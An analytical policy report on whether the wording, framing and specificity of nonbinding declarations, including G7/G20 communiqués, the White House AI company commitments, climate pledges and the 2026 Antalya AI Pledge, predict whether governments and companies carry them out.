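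Prompt wording matters little on average, but a small change can push a result that is close to the significance threshold across it. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) reports that 100 prompt wordings, from terse instructions to mock-Shakespearean prose, made very little difference to the ratings. Baumann and colleagues also found that prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. But they showed that someone who tried several models and paraphrases could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where no effect existed.

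A more common weakness is that researchers don't clearly define what they ask the model to measure. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 50 measurement tasks in leading journals. In 29, the researchers described the concept with only a word or short phrase, and in eight they reported no validation. If a prompt asks whether a declaration is "risk-framed" without defining the term, the model has to decide whether security counts as a risk.

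People can do most of the labeling for this comparison. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels protected better against false positives than 100,000 model labels. The main technology declarations since the 1970s probably number in the dozens, so two readers could label them all. Models are more useful for the much larger set of laws, budgets and strategies that came afterward.

### Scoring the preamble and the promises separately

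Whatever the method, a single score for a whole declaration can hide a difference between how the signatories describe a technology and what they agree to do about it. The opening paragraph of the Bletchley declaration has one risk term and four innovation terms, for a score of −1.10, which would put the declaration in the wrong class if used alone. The agenda at the end, which sets out joint work, has ten risk terms and one innovation term, for a score of +1.95.

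The Paris statement has the reverse pattern. The three items listed as ways "to deliver on these priorities" contain three innovation terms and no risk terms (−1.95), while the rest of the text leans slightly toward risk (+0.31). These scores are fragile because they are based on so few words. The items also include plans to monitor possible harm, through an observatory for AI's energy use and a network of observatories for its effects on jobs, but the scores don't reflect this because the items use no words from the risk list. A human reader would probably call that part of the statement mixed.

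Separate scores also avoid a circular result. One paragraph of the Seoul declaration supports efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, and it uses the word "safety" three times. If a researcher scores the whole text and then counts new safety institutes as follow-through, that paragraph both raises the risk score and predicts the outcome. Without it, Seoul's score falls from 0.55 to 0.35.

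Researchers should therefore use the preamble score as the measure of framing and record the promises as a separate variable. They need to classify each sentence by what it does, because headings are unreliable. In the New Delhi declaration, one of the few statements of what the signatories "will" do appears under the heading "Preamble", while in most of the later sections they only "take note of" or "recognize" voluntary initiatives.

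## Does the wording of a nonbinding promise predict whether it is kept?

Compliance scores for G7 and G20 summits suggest that wording details other than framing, such as a firm verb, a date, a sum of money or a named agency, only weakly predict whether governments keep a nonbinding promise. These summits provide the longest record on this question. The G7 is a group of seven large democracies and the European Union, and the G20 adds the main emerging economies. Leaders end each summit with a communiqué, a joint statement without legal force, and researchers based at the University of Toronto have scored how well governments keep the promises in these texts since 1996. Promises with dates and sums of money, which are the easiest to check, often score worse.

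### How analysts find and score a promise

The volunteer scorers follow the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). A statement counts as a commitment if it is distinct, precise enough to measure, politically binding, about the future, and about the members' own conduct. "Peace" or "prosperity" alone is too general, but "growth" is specific enough because statisticians measure it as gross domestic product.

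Whether a promise is politically binding usually depends on the verb. "Will", "pledge" and "agree" make a commitment, while "welcome", "urge" and "note" do not. "Support" depends on the context. Supporting an institution's work is a commitment, but supporting its principles is not. Under these rules, signatories of the New Delhi declaration make no commitment when they "take note of" voluntary initiatives.

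Analysts also split compound promises. A pledge to reduce dependence on imported energy through conservation and alternative sources counts as two commitments because it names two instruments. The number of commitments at a summit therefore depends partly on drafting style, and it usually far exceeds what volunteers can check. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) covered 20 of the 148 commitments from the G7's June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada.

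Each member receives +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial or unfinished work, and −1 for failure, normally over the year until the next summit. Analysts average these scores and often convert the average to a percentage:

percentage = (average + 1) / 2 × 100

At Kananaskis, for example, the leaders promised to develop a roadmap for markets in critical minerals. Five members scored 0 and three scored −1, for an average of −0.375, or 31%.

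A member also gets −1 if analysts search everywhere they can and find no evidence either way. But a member can get a good score for much less than a funded body or a binding rule, because the manual ranks actions from publicly reaffirming the promise, through assigning staff and money, up to passing new legislation.

Analysts also record which compliance catalysts each promise contains. The manual lists more than 20, and analysts mark each as present or absent. They include:

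- a numerical target, a deadline or a sum of money
- a specified agent, meaning a named body through which the members will act
- the core international organisation for the subject, such as the World Health Organization for health
- a reference to international law
- a promise by the group to monitor itself

The name "catalyst" assumes that these features help, and the data often fail to bear that out.

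### Firmer verbs, dates and money

The largest analysis, by Rapson and Kirton (2024) in *AI for Global Governance*, used 5,994 assessments of G7 commitments and 7,940 of G20 commitments. Each assessment covered one member's record on one commitment. Members fully met 62% of the G7 commitments and 54% of the G20 ones.

Other figures for the same summits are higher because they count partial compliance. A policy brief for T20 Brasil, the think-tank forum attached to Brazil's G20 presidency, put average G20 compliance at 71%. The two G20 figures are consistent if members fully met 54% of commitments, partly met about 34% (each counted as half), and failed to meet about 12%.

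Rapson and Kirton then estimated how features of a commitment, its subject and the summit were each related to compliance. They present the results as percentage effects on the probability of compliance, but these can only be changes in odds, the chance that a member complies divided by the chance that it doesn't. Digital topics, for instance, have an effect of +130% at the G7. Raising a 62% probability by 130% would give 143%, which is impossible. Raising the odds by 130% takes them from 1.63 to 3.75, or a probability of 79%. The binomial regression they used also yields changes in odds in its usual form.

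The table below converts some of the G20 results in the same way. It starts from the 54% average, so the last column is only a rough guide to size.

| Feature of the G20 commitment | Change in odds | Approximate chance of full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers met before the summit | +55% | 65% |
| More binding language | +37% | 62% |
| Digital topic | +19% | 58% |
| Multi-year timeframe | −37% | 43% |
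| Mentions a date | −40% | 41% |
| Mentions money | −55% | 35% |

Rapson and Kirton think the most plausible causes of better compliance are binding language and meetings of ministers on the same subject. They reason that firm wording may create a shared sense of urgency and that meetings help governments coordinate. But leaders may also choose firm verbs for what they already intend to do, in which case their intentions could explain both the wording and the compliance.

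The results for dates and money are harder to reconcile with the idea of a catalyst. One explanation is that vague promises are hard to break. A government that promises to "promote" investment can point to almost any programme, while one that promises $5 billion by 2025 has clearly broken its promise if it pays less. Specific promises may also be more demanding, as Downs and colleagues' argument about deep cooperation would suggest.

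The scoring rules may contribute too. Under one passage of the manual, analysts divide a multi-year target into equal annual shares, so a 2020 promise of $100 billion by 2025 requires $20 billion in the first year. A government that planned to pay most of the money at the end would get a low score in the early years. Under another passage, analysts should not use equal shares for multi-year financial commitments, so they may not have scored all such promises the same way.

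With all the variables included, Rapson and Kirton report a McFadden's pseudo R² of 7.3% for the G7 and 8.3% for the G20. They describe these as shares of the variance, but the statistic measures how much better the model fits than one with no variables, and it is usually lower than an ordinary R². Even so, the model leaves out most of what decides whether a government keeps its promise.

Results were similar on assessments not used to train the models. A logistic regression predicted 67% of the outcomes correctly, whereas always guessing "complied" would be right about 62% of the time for the G7. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 88% for the G7 and 86% for the G20. That is a large improvement, but it may be overstated. If the test set was a random sample of individual assessments, the training data probably included other members' results on the same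 promise.

### Smaller studies disagree about catalysts

If a named agency or deadline reliably helped, its effect should have the same sign in different samples. Bracht and Nguyen (2018), in *Multiple Regressions on G20 Compliance Catalysts*, started from 151 G20 commitments, which became 59 observations after they transformed the data. In *Multiple Regressions on G7/8 Compliance Catalysts* (2018), they applied the same approach to 477 commitments of the G7 and the G8, as the group was called while Russia belonged to it, and ended with 243 observations. Some of the signs conflict:

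| Catalyst | G20 coefficient | G7/8 coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Specified agent | −0.20 | +0.59 |
| Core international organisation | +0.36 | −0.76 |
| International law | −0.36 | −0.15 |

Only the reference to international law has the same sign in both models, and it is negative. The G20 model also has a squared term for the core organisation, with a coefficient of −0.55, so the effect of that catalyst changes sign within the model. Another G20 estimate, for promises that combine a multi-year timetable with a specified agent, is +1.58 on a scale that runs from −1 to +1. Estimates this large usually result from a few unusual commitments.

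Evidence on climate promises also does not show that those with deadlines are kept more often. Kirton and Kokotsis (2018), in *G7/8 Average Regression Results*, found negative but statistically insignificant coefficients for targets and timetables in G7/8 climate commitments.

Commitments that include self-monitoring seem to be kept somewhat better. *G20 Compliance on Commitments by Catalyst Type* (Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov, 2018) reported average compliance of +0.64, or 82%, for commitments with a self-accountability mechanism, against +0.37, or about 69%, for those with a timeline. But the first average is based on four commitments and the second on 17. *Models of Compliance* (Cormier, 2018), with 2,764 observations, also found a positive effect of accountability mechanisms on G8 compliance. The effect was small and significant in only one of the two models, and both models explained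 less than 0.5% of the variation.

Drafters who want a declaration carried out therefore have slightly better evidence for adding a review at the next summit than for adding a deadline.

### Did ambitious promises really do twice as well?

In a March 2026 addition to the Global Governance Program's manual, John Kirton reported that the G7's ambitious promises at Kananaskis had reached 78% compliance by December 2025, while the unambitious ones had reached 35%. If that were right, strong wording would matter a great deal.

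Kirton classified promises mainly by their verbs. Those that commit members to do more than before, such as "adopt" or "dismantle", count as high ambition. Those that commit them to no more than before, such as "reaffirm" or "continue", count as low. Twelve of the 20 scored promises were high and eight were low, and overall compliance was 75%. If L is the average for the low group, then

0.60 × 78 + 0.40 × L = 75

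L = (75 − 46.8) / 0.40 = 70.5

The low-ambition promises must therefore have averaged about 70% compliance. The 35% is half of that because the formula Kirton used for an "ambition-adjusted" score halves the compliance of low-ambition promises before combining the groups. The adjusted total, 0.60 × 78 + 0.40 × 35, is about 61%, as he reported. He then treated the halved figure as if it were the actual compliance rate.

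Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's December scores for individual promises confirm this. The eight promises whose verbs best fit the low group average 71%, and the other twelve average 78%. Without one promise, the critical minerals roadmap, the low group also averages 78%. By June 2026 the low group's average had risen to 74%, or 80% without the roadmap, and the other group's had risen to 84%.

The classification is also unstable. A 2020 list in the same manual classifies "will support" as strongly binding, but the 2026 scheme classifies "support" as weak. Moving one promise, "We will support countries facing debt challenges", into the high group would narrow the December gap from about seven points to three.

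Kirton reported a wider gap for the 1996 Lyon summit, where 12 ambitious promises averaged 78% and nine unambitious ones averaged 60%. The 60% can't be a halved score, since doubling it would give 120%. But with only 21 promises, one or two failures could produce much of the difference. The two averages also combine to about 70%, not the 72% he gave for all 21.

Verbs also don't measure the depth of a promise in Downs and colleagues' sense. "Promote public and private investment in quantum science" counts as ambitious, and all eight members scored +1 on it, but several had already been funding quantum research for years.

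### What companies did after promising the White House

The US government collected promises about AI from seven companies in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. These promises are separate from the ones companies made at the Seoul summit. The White House presented the US promises under the headings of safety, security and trust, so they are mostly about preventing harm.

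In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to an excerpt from the original text. Two researchers scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met.

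The researchers agreed on 75.6% of the 480 initial scores and settled the rest by discussion. They call this substantial agreement, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.51 if points were about as common in the initial scores as in the final ones. That is below the level at which Krippendorff would draw even tentative conclusions. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

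The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The averages for each commitment also varied widely:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
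| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The paper's abstract reports a score of 17% for the commitment to secure them, but the detailed scores work out to 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which has all three points in the detailed scores but is listed in the text among the companies with none. Removing its points gives 17%.

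The 92% for watermarking is also misleading, because half the companies made no audio or visual models and got the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

Companies scored well where publicity helped them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also promotes the models. They scored poorly on security, where they may have good reason to keep details secret. Only the commitment on public reporting required disclosure, so a low score on another commitment may mean that a company kept its promise privately.

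Vague promises were often easier to satisfy, as at the G20. Twelve companies earned the point for advancing AI safety research, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for testing all the risks listed in the commitment. Vague wording also left much to the scorers' judgment. The promise to "empower" trust and safety teams was also vague, but only Google and Inflection earned that point, because the researchers required evidence that a team had adequate resources or authority.

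The strongest evidence against wording as an explanation is that companies signed essentially the same text, with a small change in which models it covered, yet their scores ranged from 13% to 83%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, and the September group averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the July group's existing practices better.

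### How often do binding requirements fare better?

A score of 53% is hard to judge without knowing how often organisations carry out legally binding duties. For AI, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, could verify that fewer than 40% of 45 binding US federal requirements had been carried out. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) still repeat this figure in *Between Niti and Nyaya*.

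Lawrence and colleagues listed every instruction to federal agencies in three laws: a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had carried out each one.

The abstract gives the figure as "fewer than 40 percent," and the detailed results are lower. Of the 45 requirements, the researchers verified about 27% as implemented, found that agencies had missed 16%, and could not determine the status of 58%. The paper gives the number implemented as 11, but only 12 matches the 27% and adds up to 45 with the seven missed and 26 undetermined requirements.

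The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 27% to 84%, depending on how many of the unsettled requirements agencies had met without leaving public evidence. The lower figure is the right one to compare with Wang and colleagues' 53%, because they gave no points where they found no evidence. The comparison doesn't show that voluntary promises work better than law, because the companies chose whether to sign and had reason to advertise what they did, while the agencies had no choice. But a 50% success rate isn't obviously bad for a nonbinding promise, and turning a promise into law may not be enough to get it carried out.

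The evidence on deadlines is again mixed. Under the two executive orders, agencies more often met requirements that had a deadline and a specific product, but under the AI in Government Act, they met none of the four requirements with deadlines. Some of the work agencies finished was very late, including a memo on how to regulate AI issued about 16 months after its deadline.

Scoring agencies only on whether they published a required plan can also count empty compliance as a success. By late 2022, only five of the 41 agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI had done so, and one of the five, the Department of Energy, had written "None" in every section.

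Public scrutiny may have helped. After Lawrence and colleagues released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies published inventories of how they used AI or explained why they had none. They may have been about to do this anyway, but the timing fits with the slightly better results for self-monitoring at the G20.

Later binding rules were not always permanent. Gaikwad and colleagues describe a 2024 federal memo that required notice and a way to opt out for people affected by government AI. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements. A count of binding rules should therefore include when each one began and whether it is still in force.

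### Selected promises and unproved causes

All the summit scores are based on selected commitments rather than a random sample. Under the Global Governance Program's manual, the research groups choose priority commitments for their importance and for balance across subjects. They may also favour commitments that members can fulfil within a year and for which reliable information exists. These criteria probably raise the average score, since promises that take longer or are poorly documented are less likely to be chosen.

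Analysts' choice of which promises to score can also distort comparisons between types of wording. Larionova and colleagues counted 46 G20 commitments that gave a task to an outside body, and analysts had scored none of them. Scoring a random sample of the unscored promises, such as the 128 left over from Kananaskis, would show how large the distortion is.

The scores also don't prove that a promise caused the action. The manual calls for conscious new or altered effort after the summit, but a promise that a government fulfils by chance can also count as compliance. Analysts give more weight to actions clearly linked to the summit but don't require such a link. Wang and colleagues likewise could not tell what companies would have done without the commitments.

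Causal evidence matters less for predicting compliance than for advising drafters. If firm verbs were reliably associated with compliance, a forecaster could use them to predict it even if the verbs themselves had no effect. A drafter who strengthened a verb to change a government's behaviour would need to know that the wording affects behaviour.

The larger gap in the evidence on framing is that nobody has coded these promises by whether they aim to prevent harm or to gain from something. Subject matter is a poor substitute, because results vary widely among similar subjects. In Rapson and Kirton's G20 results, commitments on terrorism did well (+52%) and those on crime and corruption did badly (−38%), though both concern dangers. Among subjects mostly about gains, macroeconomic policy did very well at the G20 (+110%), while trade did badly at the G7 (−24%). Environmental promises did well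 at the G7 (+35%) and badly at the G20 (−19%).

The closest thing to a framing variable is whether a commitment mentions democracy or human rights. G7 commitments that did had 105% higher odds of compliance, which is another reason not to merge rights-framed texts with risk-framed ones.

The federal requirements may show a similar pattern. Lawrence and colleagues verified that 39% of the requirements in the order on AI leadership, which mainly promoted the technology, had been implemented, against 13% for the order on trustworthy AI, which combined wider use with safeguards. But the leadership order was nearly two years older, and they couldn't determine the status of 75% of the requirements in the trustworthy AI order.

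Two readers could classify the summit promises by framing by hand. Dividing the number of assessments used by Rapson and Kirton by the number of members gives roughly 1,100 commitments. A single summit would not be enough. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen list six promises under the digital economy at Kananaskis. Five were about spreading or developing technology and averaged 91%, while the only one about preventing harm, on protecting data from quantum computers, scored 88%.

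## What followed climate declarations framed around danger and around clean technology?

Environmental agreements have a longer record than AI declarations, and the most systematic study of them gives little support to the idea that stating a goal changes policy. In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) examined 696 international environmental agreements and found only two problems, acid rain in Europe and damage to the ozone layer, on which an aspirational goal might have influenced what governments did.

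### Aspirational goals inside treaties

They define an aspirational goal as one that is specific, ambitious and not legally binding. Their main example is the 2015 Paris Agreement's aim of limiting global warming to 1.5°C. They found a challenging objective in 371 of the 696 agreements, or 53%, although the paper gives the share as 32%. They dropped 145 with vague objectives and 22 with unambitious ones, leaving 204. Of these, they excluded 111 that also set binding targets for the same purpose, because the binding part could explain any change in policy. That left 93 treaties on 18 subjects. Eight of the subjects, covered by 80 treaties, were regional or global problems like climate change.

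The eight are climate change before Paris, ozone, acid rain, pollution from ships, sea fishing, smoke haze in Southeast Asia, desertification and plant pests. For each, the researchers asked whether governments had begun to measure progress and had made costly changes they would not otherwise have made. For five of the eight, they found no convincing sign of this. Southeast Asian governments, for example, agreed in 2002 to prevent haze from forest fires, but Indonesia did not ratify the agreement until 2014, and the agreement's coordinating centre did not open until 2023.

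For the other three subjects, they compared the sequence of events with six explanations of how a goal might work:

- It shows governments what other governments want and gives them a starting point for negotiations.
- It turns expert knowledge into a simple target that governments can use.
- Governments come to see it as legitimate and follow it to protect their reputation.
- Cities, companies and other organisations adopt it without waiting for their governments.
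- Campaigners and voters use it to put pressure on a reluctant government.
- It strengthens support in countries that already favour action, which then draw others along through trade rules, aid or cheaper technology.

They found some support for only the last two. If a goal helped at all, it seemed to do so only when a large group of governments and campaigners already wanted action.

Seven of the eight goals were about preventing or limiting harm, and the fishing goal combined conservation with sustainable use. Risk framing was therefore not enough to produce a change in policy. But the study has no comparable set of goals about spreading a technology, so we can't learn from it whether such goals would have done better. Benveniste and colleagues mention that wording about catastrophe might trigger the loss aversion described in prospect theory, but they didn't test this.

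### Why acid rain, ozone and oil tankers did better

In a 1979 convention on air pollution, governments promised only to "endeavour to limit" it. In 1985, 21 governments and the European Community signed a protocol to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30%. European emissions of acid-forming gases fell 45% between 1980 and 1994. However, most West European governments had committed to large reductions before anyone negotiated a protocol. France supported reductions after calculating that its nuclear programme would lower its emissions. Downs and colleagues warned about this pattern, in which governments promise what they already plan to do.

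Britain may be an exception. It was Europe's largest polluter, and Margaret Thatcher's government resisted further commitments until the second half of the 1980s. Campaigners may have used the international goal to press the government to change, but Benveniste and colleagues think the goal's effect was marginal at most. North Sea gas was starting to replace coal, the science had become clearer, and the Green Party won 15% of the British vote in the 1989 European elections.

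The ozone case is stronger. Negotiators regarded the 1985 Vienna Convention as a symbolic victory, but two years later the Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by 1999. The protocol's preamble included the "ultimate objective" of eliminating ozone-depleting substances. Britain led the opposition to a phase-out target in December 1987, but in March 1989 it hosted a conference where governments broadly agreed that they should eventually ban CFCs. In 1992 the parties to the protocol agreed to stop using them by 1996.

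Campaigners had organised boycotts of CFC sprays in Britain, which fits the idea that a goal helps people put pressure on their own government. But scientists had also just reported that ozone was disappearing faster than their models predicted. The researchers could not separate the effect of the goal from that of this news, and concluded that governments might have agreed on a rapid phase-out even without the goal.

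In the third case, oil pollution from tankers, governments adopted a goal in 1973 of completely eliminating intentional oil pollution at sea. Effective rules followed, but the goal contributed little to them. By then the shipping industry had developed a cheap procedure that reduced discharges, which made limits easier to accept. A later requirement for separate ballast tanks was expensive, but owners complied almost fully. The United States had threatened in 1977 to impose it unilaterally on every tanker entering its ports.

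Binding rules followed in all three cases, so a simple count of follow-through would include them all. Only the history of each case shows that the goals probably did little to bring those rules about.

### Why the study may miss some effects

Benveniste and colleagues studied goals inside treaties, not free-standing declarations. A treaty usually comes with regular meetings and a secretariat, so a declaration without these might achieve even less. But the study also excluded every agreement that paired a goal with a binding target, and goals may work best when paired this way. Some of the goals studied are also vague. The Vienna Convention's aim to "protect human health and the environment" from ozone damage is much less specific than a temperature limit.

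They also required costly policy changes, so a new office or fund would not be enough by itself. In *Is Soft Law Really Soft?*, Anaya-Torres examines such outcomes in the decisions governments make at the annual UN climate conferences (COPs). These decisions are in principle nonbinding, yet governments used them to create the Green Climate Fund and the Loss and Damage Fund. A 2010 decision also contained the 2°C limit that governments wrote into the Paris Agreement five years later. However, these decisions had an advantage over most technology declarations because governments made them under an existing treaty and met again every year.

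Whether an obligation is legally binding doesn't seem to explain much about compliance on its own. Lawrence and Wong (2017), in *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement*, report that studies comparing binding and nonbinding obligations are inconclusive, but that precise obligations have tended to go with better compliance. This seems to contradict the G20 results, where members less often kept promises that mentioned dates or money. One possible reason for the difference is that precise environmental rules often come with procedures for dealing with noncompliance, which Lawrence and Wong consider essential. G20 promises have no comparable procedures.

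Another weakness of the Paris temperature goal is that it is hard to work out what it requires of any one country. Benveniste and colleagues calculate that policies in place by 2023 would cut 2030 emissions by about 10 billion tonnes from the 66 billion expected under 2010 policies. That is roughly 80% of the reduction governments had pledged. Meeting the 1.5°C goal would require cutting another 19 to 22 billion tonnes beyond the pledges, and the agreement doesn't divide that gap among countries.

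### Two declarations about danger

The 1987 London declaration on the North Sea assigned responsibility to each government. Ministers from the surrounding countries promised to cut nutrient releases into vulnerable areas, and toxic substances reaching the sea through rivers, by about half between 1985 and 1995. Nutrients such as nitrogen and phosphorus feed algae, which can use up the oxygen that fish need. The ministers also set dates for ending the burning and dumping of industrial waste at sea.

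Binding rules followed fairly quickly. In 1991 the European Community adopted directives on urban waste water and on nitrates from farming. In 1992 governments signed the OSPAR convention to protect the north-east Atlantic, and it came into force in 1998. The political scientists Jon Birger Skjærseth, Olav Schram Stokke and Jørgen Wettestad have argued that nonbinding declarations of this kind let governments set more ambitious goals and put pressure on more reluctant governments when they later negotiate binding rules. But they found that binding rules were generally better for carrying out the goals.

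Governments were under other pressure besides the declaration. In 1988 a large bloom of toxic algae off Scandinavia and a virus that killed thousands of North Sea seals brought the issue to public attention. Commissions that already regulated dumping and pollution from land could also turn the promises into detailed measures.

Phosphorus and nitrogen make an especially useful comparison because the framing, target and deadline were the same for both. By 1995 most of the countries had cut phosphorus by about half, but nitrogen had fallen by only about a quarter. Governments could reduce phosphorus by changing detergents and improving sewage works. Much of the nitrogen came from farms, where it was harder to control and farmers had strong political support.

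The Global Methane Pledge, which the United States and the European Union launched at the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, also has a numerical target with a deadline. Its participants, now around 160, aim to cut methane emissions from human activity by at least 30% from 2020 levels by 2030. But the target is collective, and a government can join without promising a particular cut of its own. Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas, so the pledge is mainly about limiting harm.

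Emissions are not on track to meet the target. In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected that under existing laws they would be about 5% higher in 2030 than in 2020. If governments fully carried out their national plans, emissions would be about 8% lower, far short of the 30% target.

Some participants did pass laws. The EU adopted a regulation on methane from the energy industry in 2024, but the European Commission had published its methane strategy a year before the pledge. The US Environmental Protection Agency proposed new limits for oil and gas producers on the day the pledge launched, so its officials must have prepared them earlier. Congress added a charge on methane in 2022 and then postponed it to 2034. The pledge may have helped these measures, but at least two of them were planned before it.

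The availability of cheap technical fixes was not enough here. Oil and gas companies can stop a large share of their leaks at little or no net cost because they can sell the gas they save. But they have to find the leaks first, and many of the participating countries don't require them to look.

### Two declarations about clean technology

Among declarations about opportunity, Mission Innovation is the closest counterpart to the North Sea promise. Twenty governments launched it at the Paris climate conference in November 2015, and each said it would seek to double its public spending on clean-energy research over five years. Together they were spending about $15 billion a year, so the target was about $30 billion a year.

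Total spending by Mission Innovation's members rose but did not double, and after five years they were still several billion dollars a year short. The United States planned to raise its spending from $6.4 billion to $12.8 billion. President Trump, who took office in 2017, proposed deep cuts. Congress rejected most of them but didn't approve enough money to meet the original target. Five days before the launch, Britain announced that it would double its energy innovation programme. Its ministers may have timed the announcement for the conference, so we can't tell whether Mission Innovation caused the increase or only gave them an occasion to announce it.

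The Breakthrough Agenda was launched at the same 2021 conference as the Global Methane Pledge, and the United States, the EU and Britain joined both. Its members want clean technology to be the most affordable, accessible and attractive choice in sectors such as power, road transport and steel by 2030. The goal has no numerical target and doesn't assign each government a share of the work.

The International Energy Agency and its partners publish a report on the agenda every year, so it gets more regular scrutiny than most declarations. The 2023 report found only modest progress on international cooperation since the first report. Governments have responded by agreeing on lists of joint actions, but the reports are the agenda's clearest product so far. Regular reporting may also affect promises more than actions. Benveniste and colleagues cite experiments in which a system of pledges and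 reviews affected what participants pledged more than what they contributed, although people who pledged more did tend to contribute more.

A declaration about technology can include firm numbers. The Global Renewables Alliance's *COP29 Global Energy Storage and Grids Pledge* lists more than 170 governments and organisations that promised to deploy 1,500 gigawatts of energy storage and develop 25 million kilometres of power grids by 2030. But these are collective totals, like the methane target.

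### What separates these cases besides framing

| | North Sea (1987) | Global Methane Pledge (2021) | Mission Innovation (2015) | Breakthrough Agenda (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Risk | Risk | Innovation | Innovation |
| Number | About 50% cut | 30% cut | Double spending | None |
| Deadline | 1995 | 2030 | Five years | 2030 |
| Target for each government | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Existing regulator | Yes | In some countries | Not needed | No |
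| Cheap technical fix | For phosphorus | For many leaks | Not applicable | Varies by sector |
| Result | Phosphorus about halved, nitrogen down about a quarter | Emissions on course to rise | Spending up but not doubled | Annual reports and joint actions |

In this small group, the two declarations that gave each government its own target achieved more of what they called for than the two that didn't. Of the two with individual targets, one was framed around danger and the other around opportunity. People can name the governments that miss their own targets, but when a collective target is missed, each government can blame the others.

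Four well-known cases can't establish a rule, and the two from 2021 have until 2030 to improve. The comparison between phosphorus and nitrogen is somewhat more convincing, because framing and deadlines can't explain a difference between two pollutants covered by the same declaration. It suggests that cost and the strength of opposition matter a lot.

The North Sea declaration called for limits on pollution and led to binding rules, while Mission Innovation called for more research funding and led to funding increases. The North Sea targets needed a regulator to turn percentages into permits and standards. A research ministry needs only a larger budget, but the next government can cut that budget more easily than it can repeal a directive.

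### Which promises in the Antalya AI Pledge could outsiders check?

In November 2026 Türkiye, the host of the COP31 climate conference, launched the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. Its signatories want to use AI for climate action and reduce the electricity, water and materials that AI consumes. They affirm that the pledge's objectives "create no new obligations".

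The pledge is best classified as mixed. It would score −1.10, on the innovation side, with the word list used for the AI summit declarations, because its main text contains four innovation terms and one risk term. The risk term comes from "disaster risk reduction", which is unrelated to harm caused by AI, and the list has no words for electricity demand or electronic waste.

It covers four areas: cleaner power and infrastructure, responsible design and purchasing, reporting of environmental impacts, and finance for climate uses of AI. None of the four has a numerical target or its own deadline. Governments can also choose from a list of additional voluntary commitments. Some are easier to check than others:

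| Promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Begin publishing an inventory of energy use and emissions from digital technology | Whether the inventory exists, though there is no date for the first one |
| Progressively ask AI providers to disclose environmental data | Whether the government has published a request or put one in its contracts |
| Progressively require low-emission power for AI infrastructure | Whether a rule exists, though not whether it is strict enough or on time |
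| Progressively adopt guidelines or purchasing requirements for data centres | Whether either exists, though a weak guideline would be enough |
| Increase the share of data centres running on low-emission power | Any increase, but only if someone publishes the starting share |
| Mobilise finance and computing access for developing countries | Very little, because no donor has promised a particular amount |
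| Take stock at each COP from 2027 to 2030 | Whether the reviews take place |

The inventory is the most useful of these promises because it would provide the data needed to check some of the others. None is a measurable commitment yet, but a government could make one measurable by adding its own figures and deadline.

ITU (2026) nevertheless described the signatories as committing to "measurable actions". Türkiye's industry minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, announced 80 endorsements and 271 "concrete" commitments on the morning of the launch, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* (2026). That is about 3.4 commitments per endorsement. If most of them were chosen from the list, they are only as concrete as its wording.

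Few governments have joined the COP31 AI pledge. *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026) reported 90 endorsements at launch, including nine countries, and named the Chinese company Alibaba as the only large technology firm. Apart from South Korea, the countries were small. Amazon, which did not sign, declined to comment on the pledge but mentioned a new target to cut the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. That target is more measurable than anything in the pledge's four areas.

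Kacır said Türkiye also aims to have at least one gigawatt of data-centre capacity by 2030 and to get at least 60% of the electricity from low-carbon sources through long-term contracts. These targets come from an AI plan the government announced in June, five months before the launch, so they can't count as follow-through on the pledge.

The World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) welcomed the attention to both sides of AI's effect on the climate but criticised the lack of accountability mechanisms and noted that signatories had not committed to involving communities in decisions about data centres. António Guterres had already made a firmer demand. In June, according to UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026), he asked major AI companies to commit to running all their data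 centres on renewable energy by 2030. Outsiders could check whether companies met that target if the companies agreed to it and published the data.

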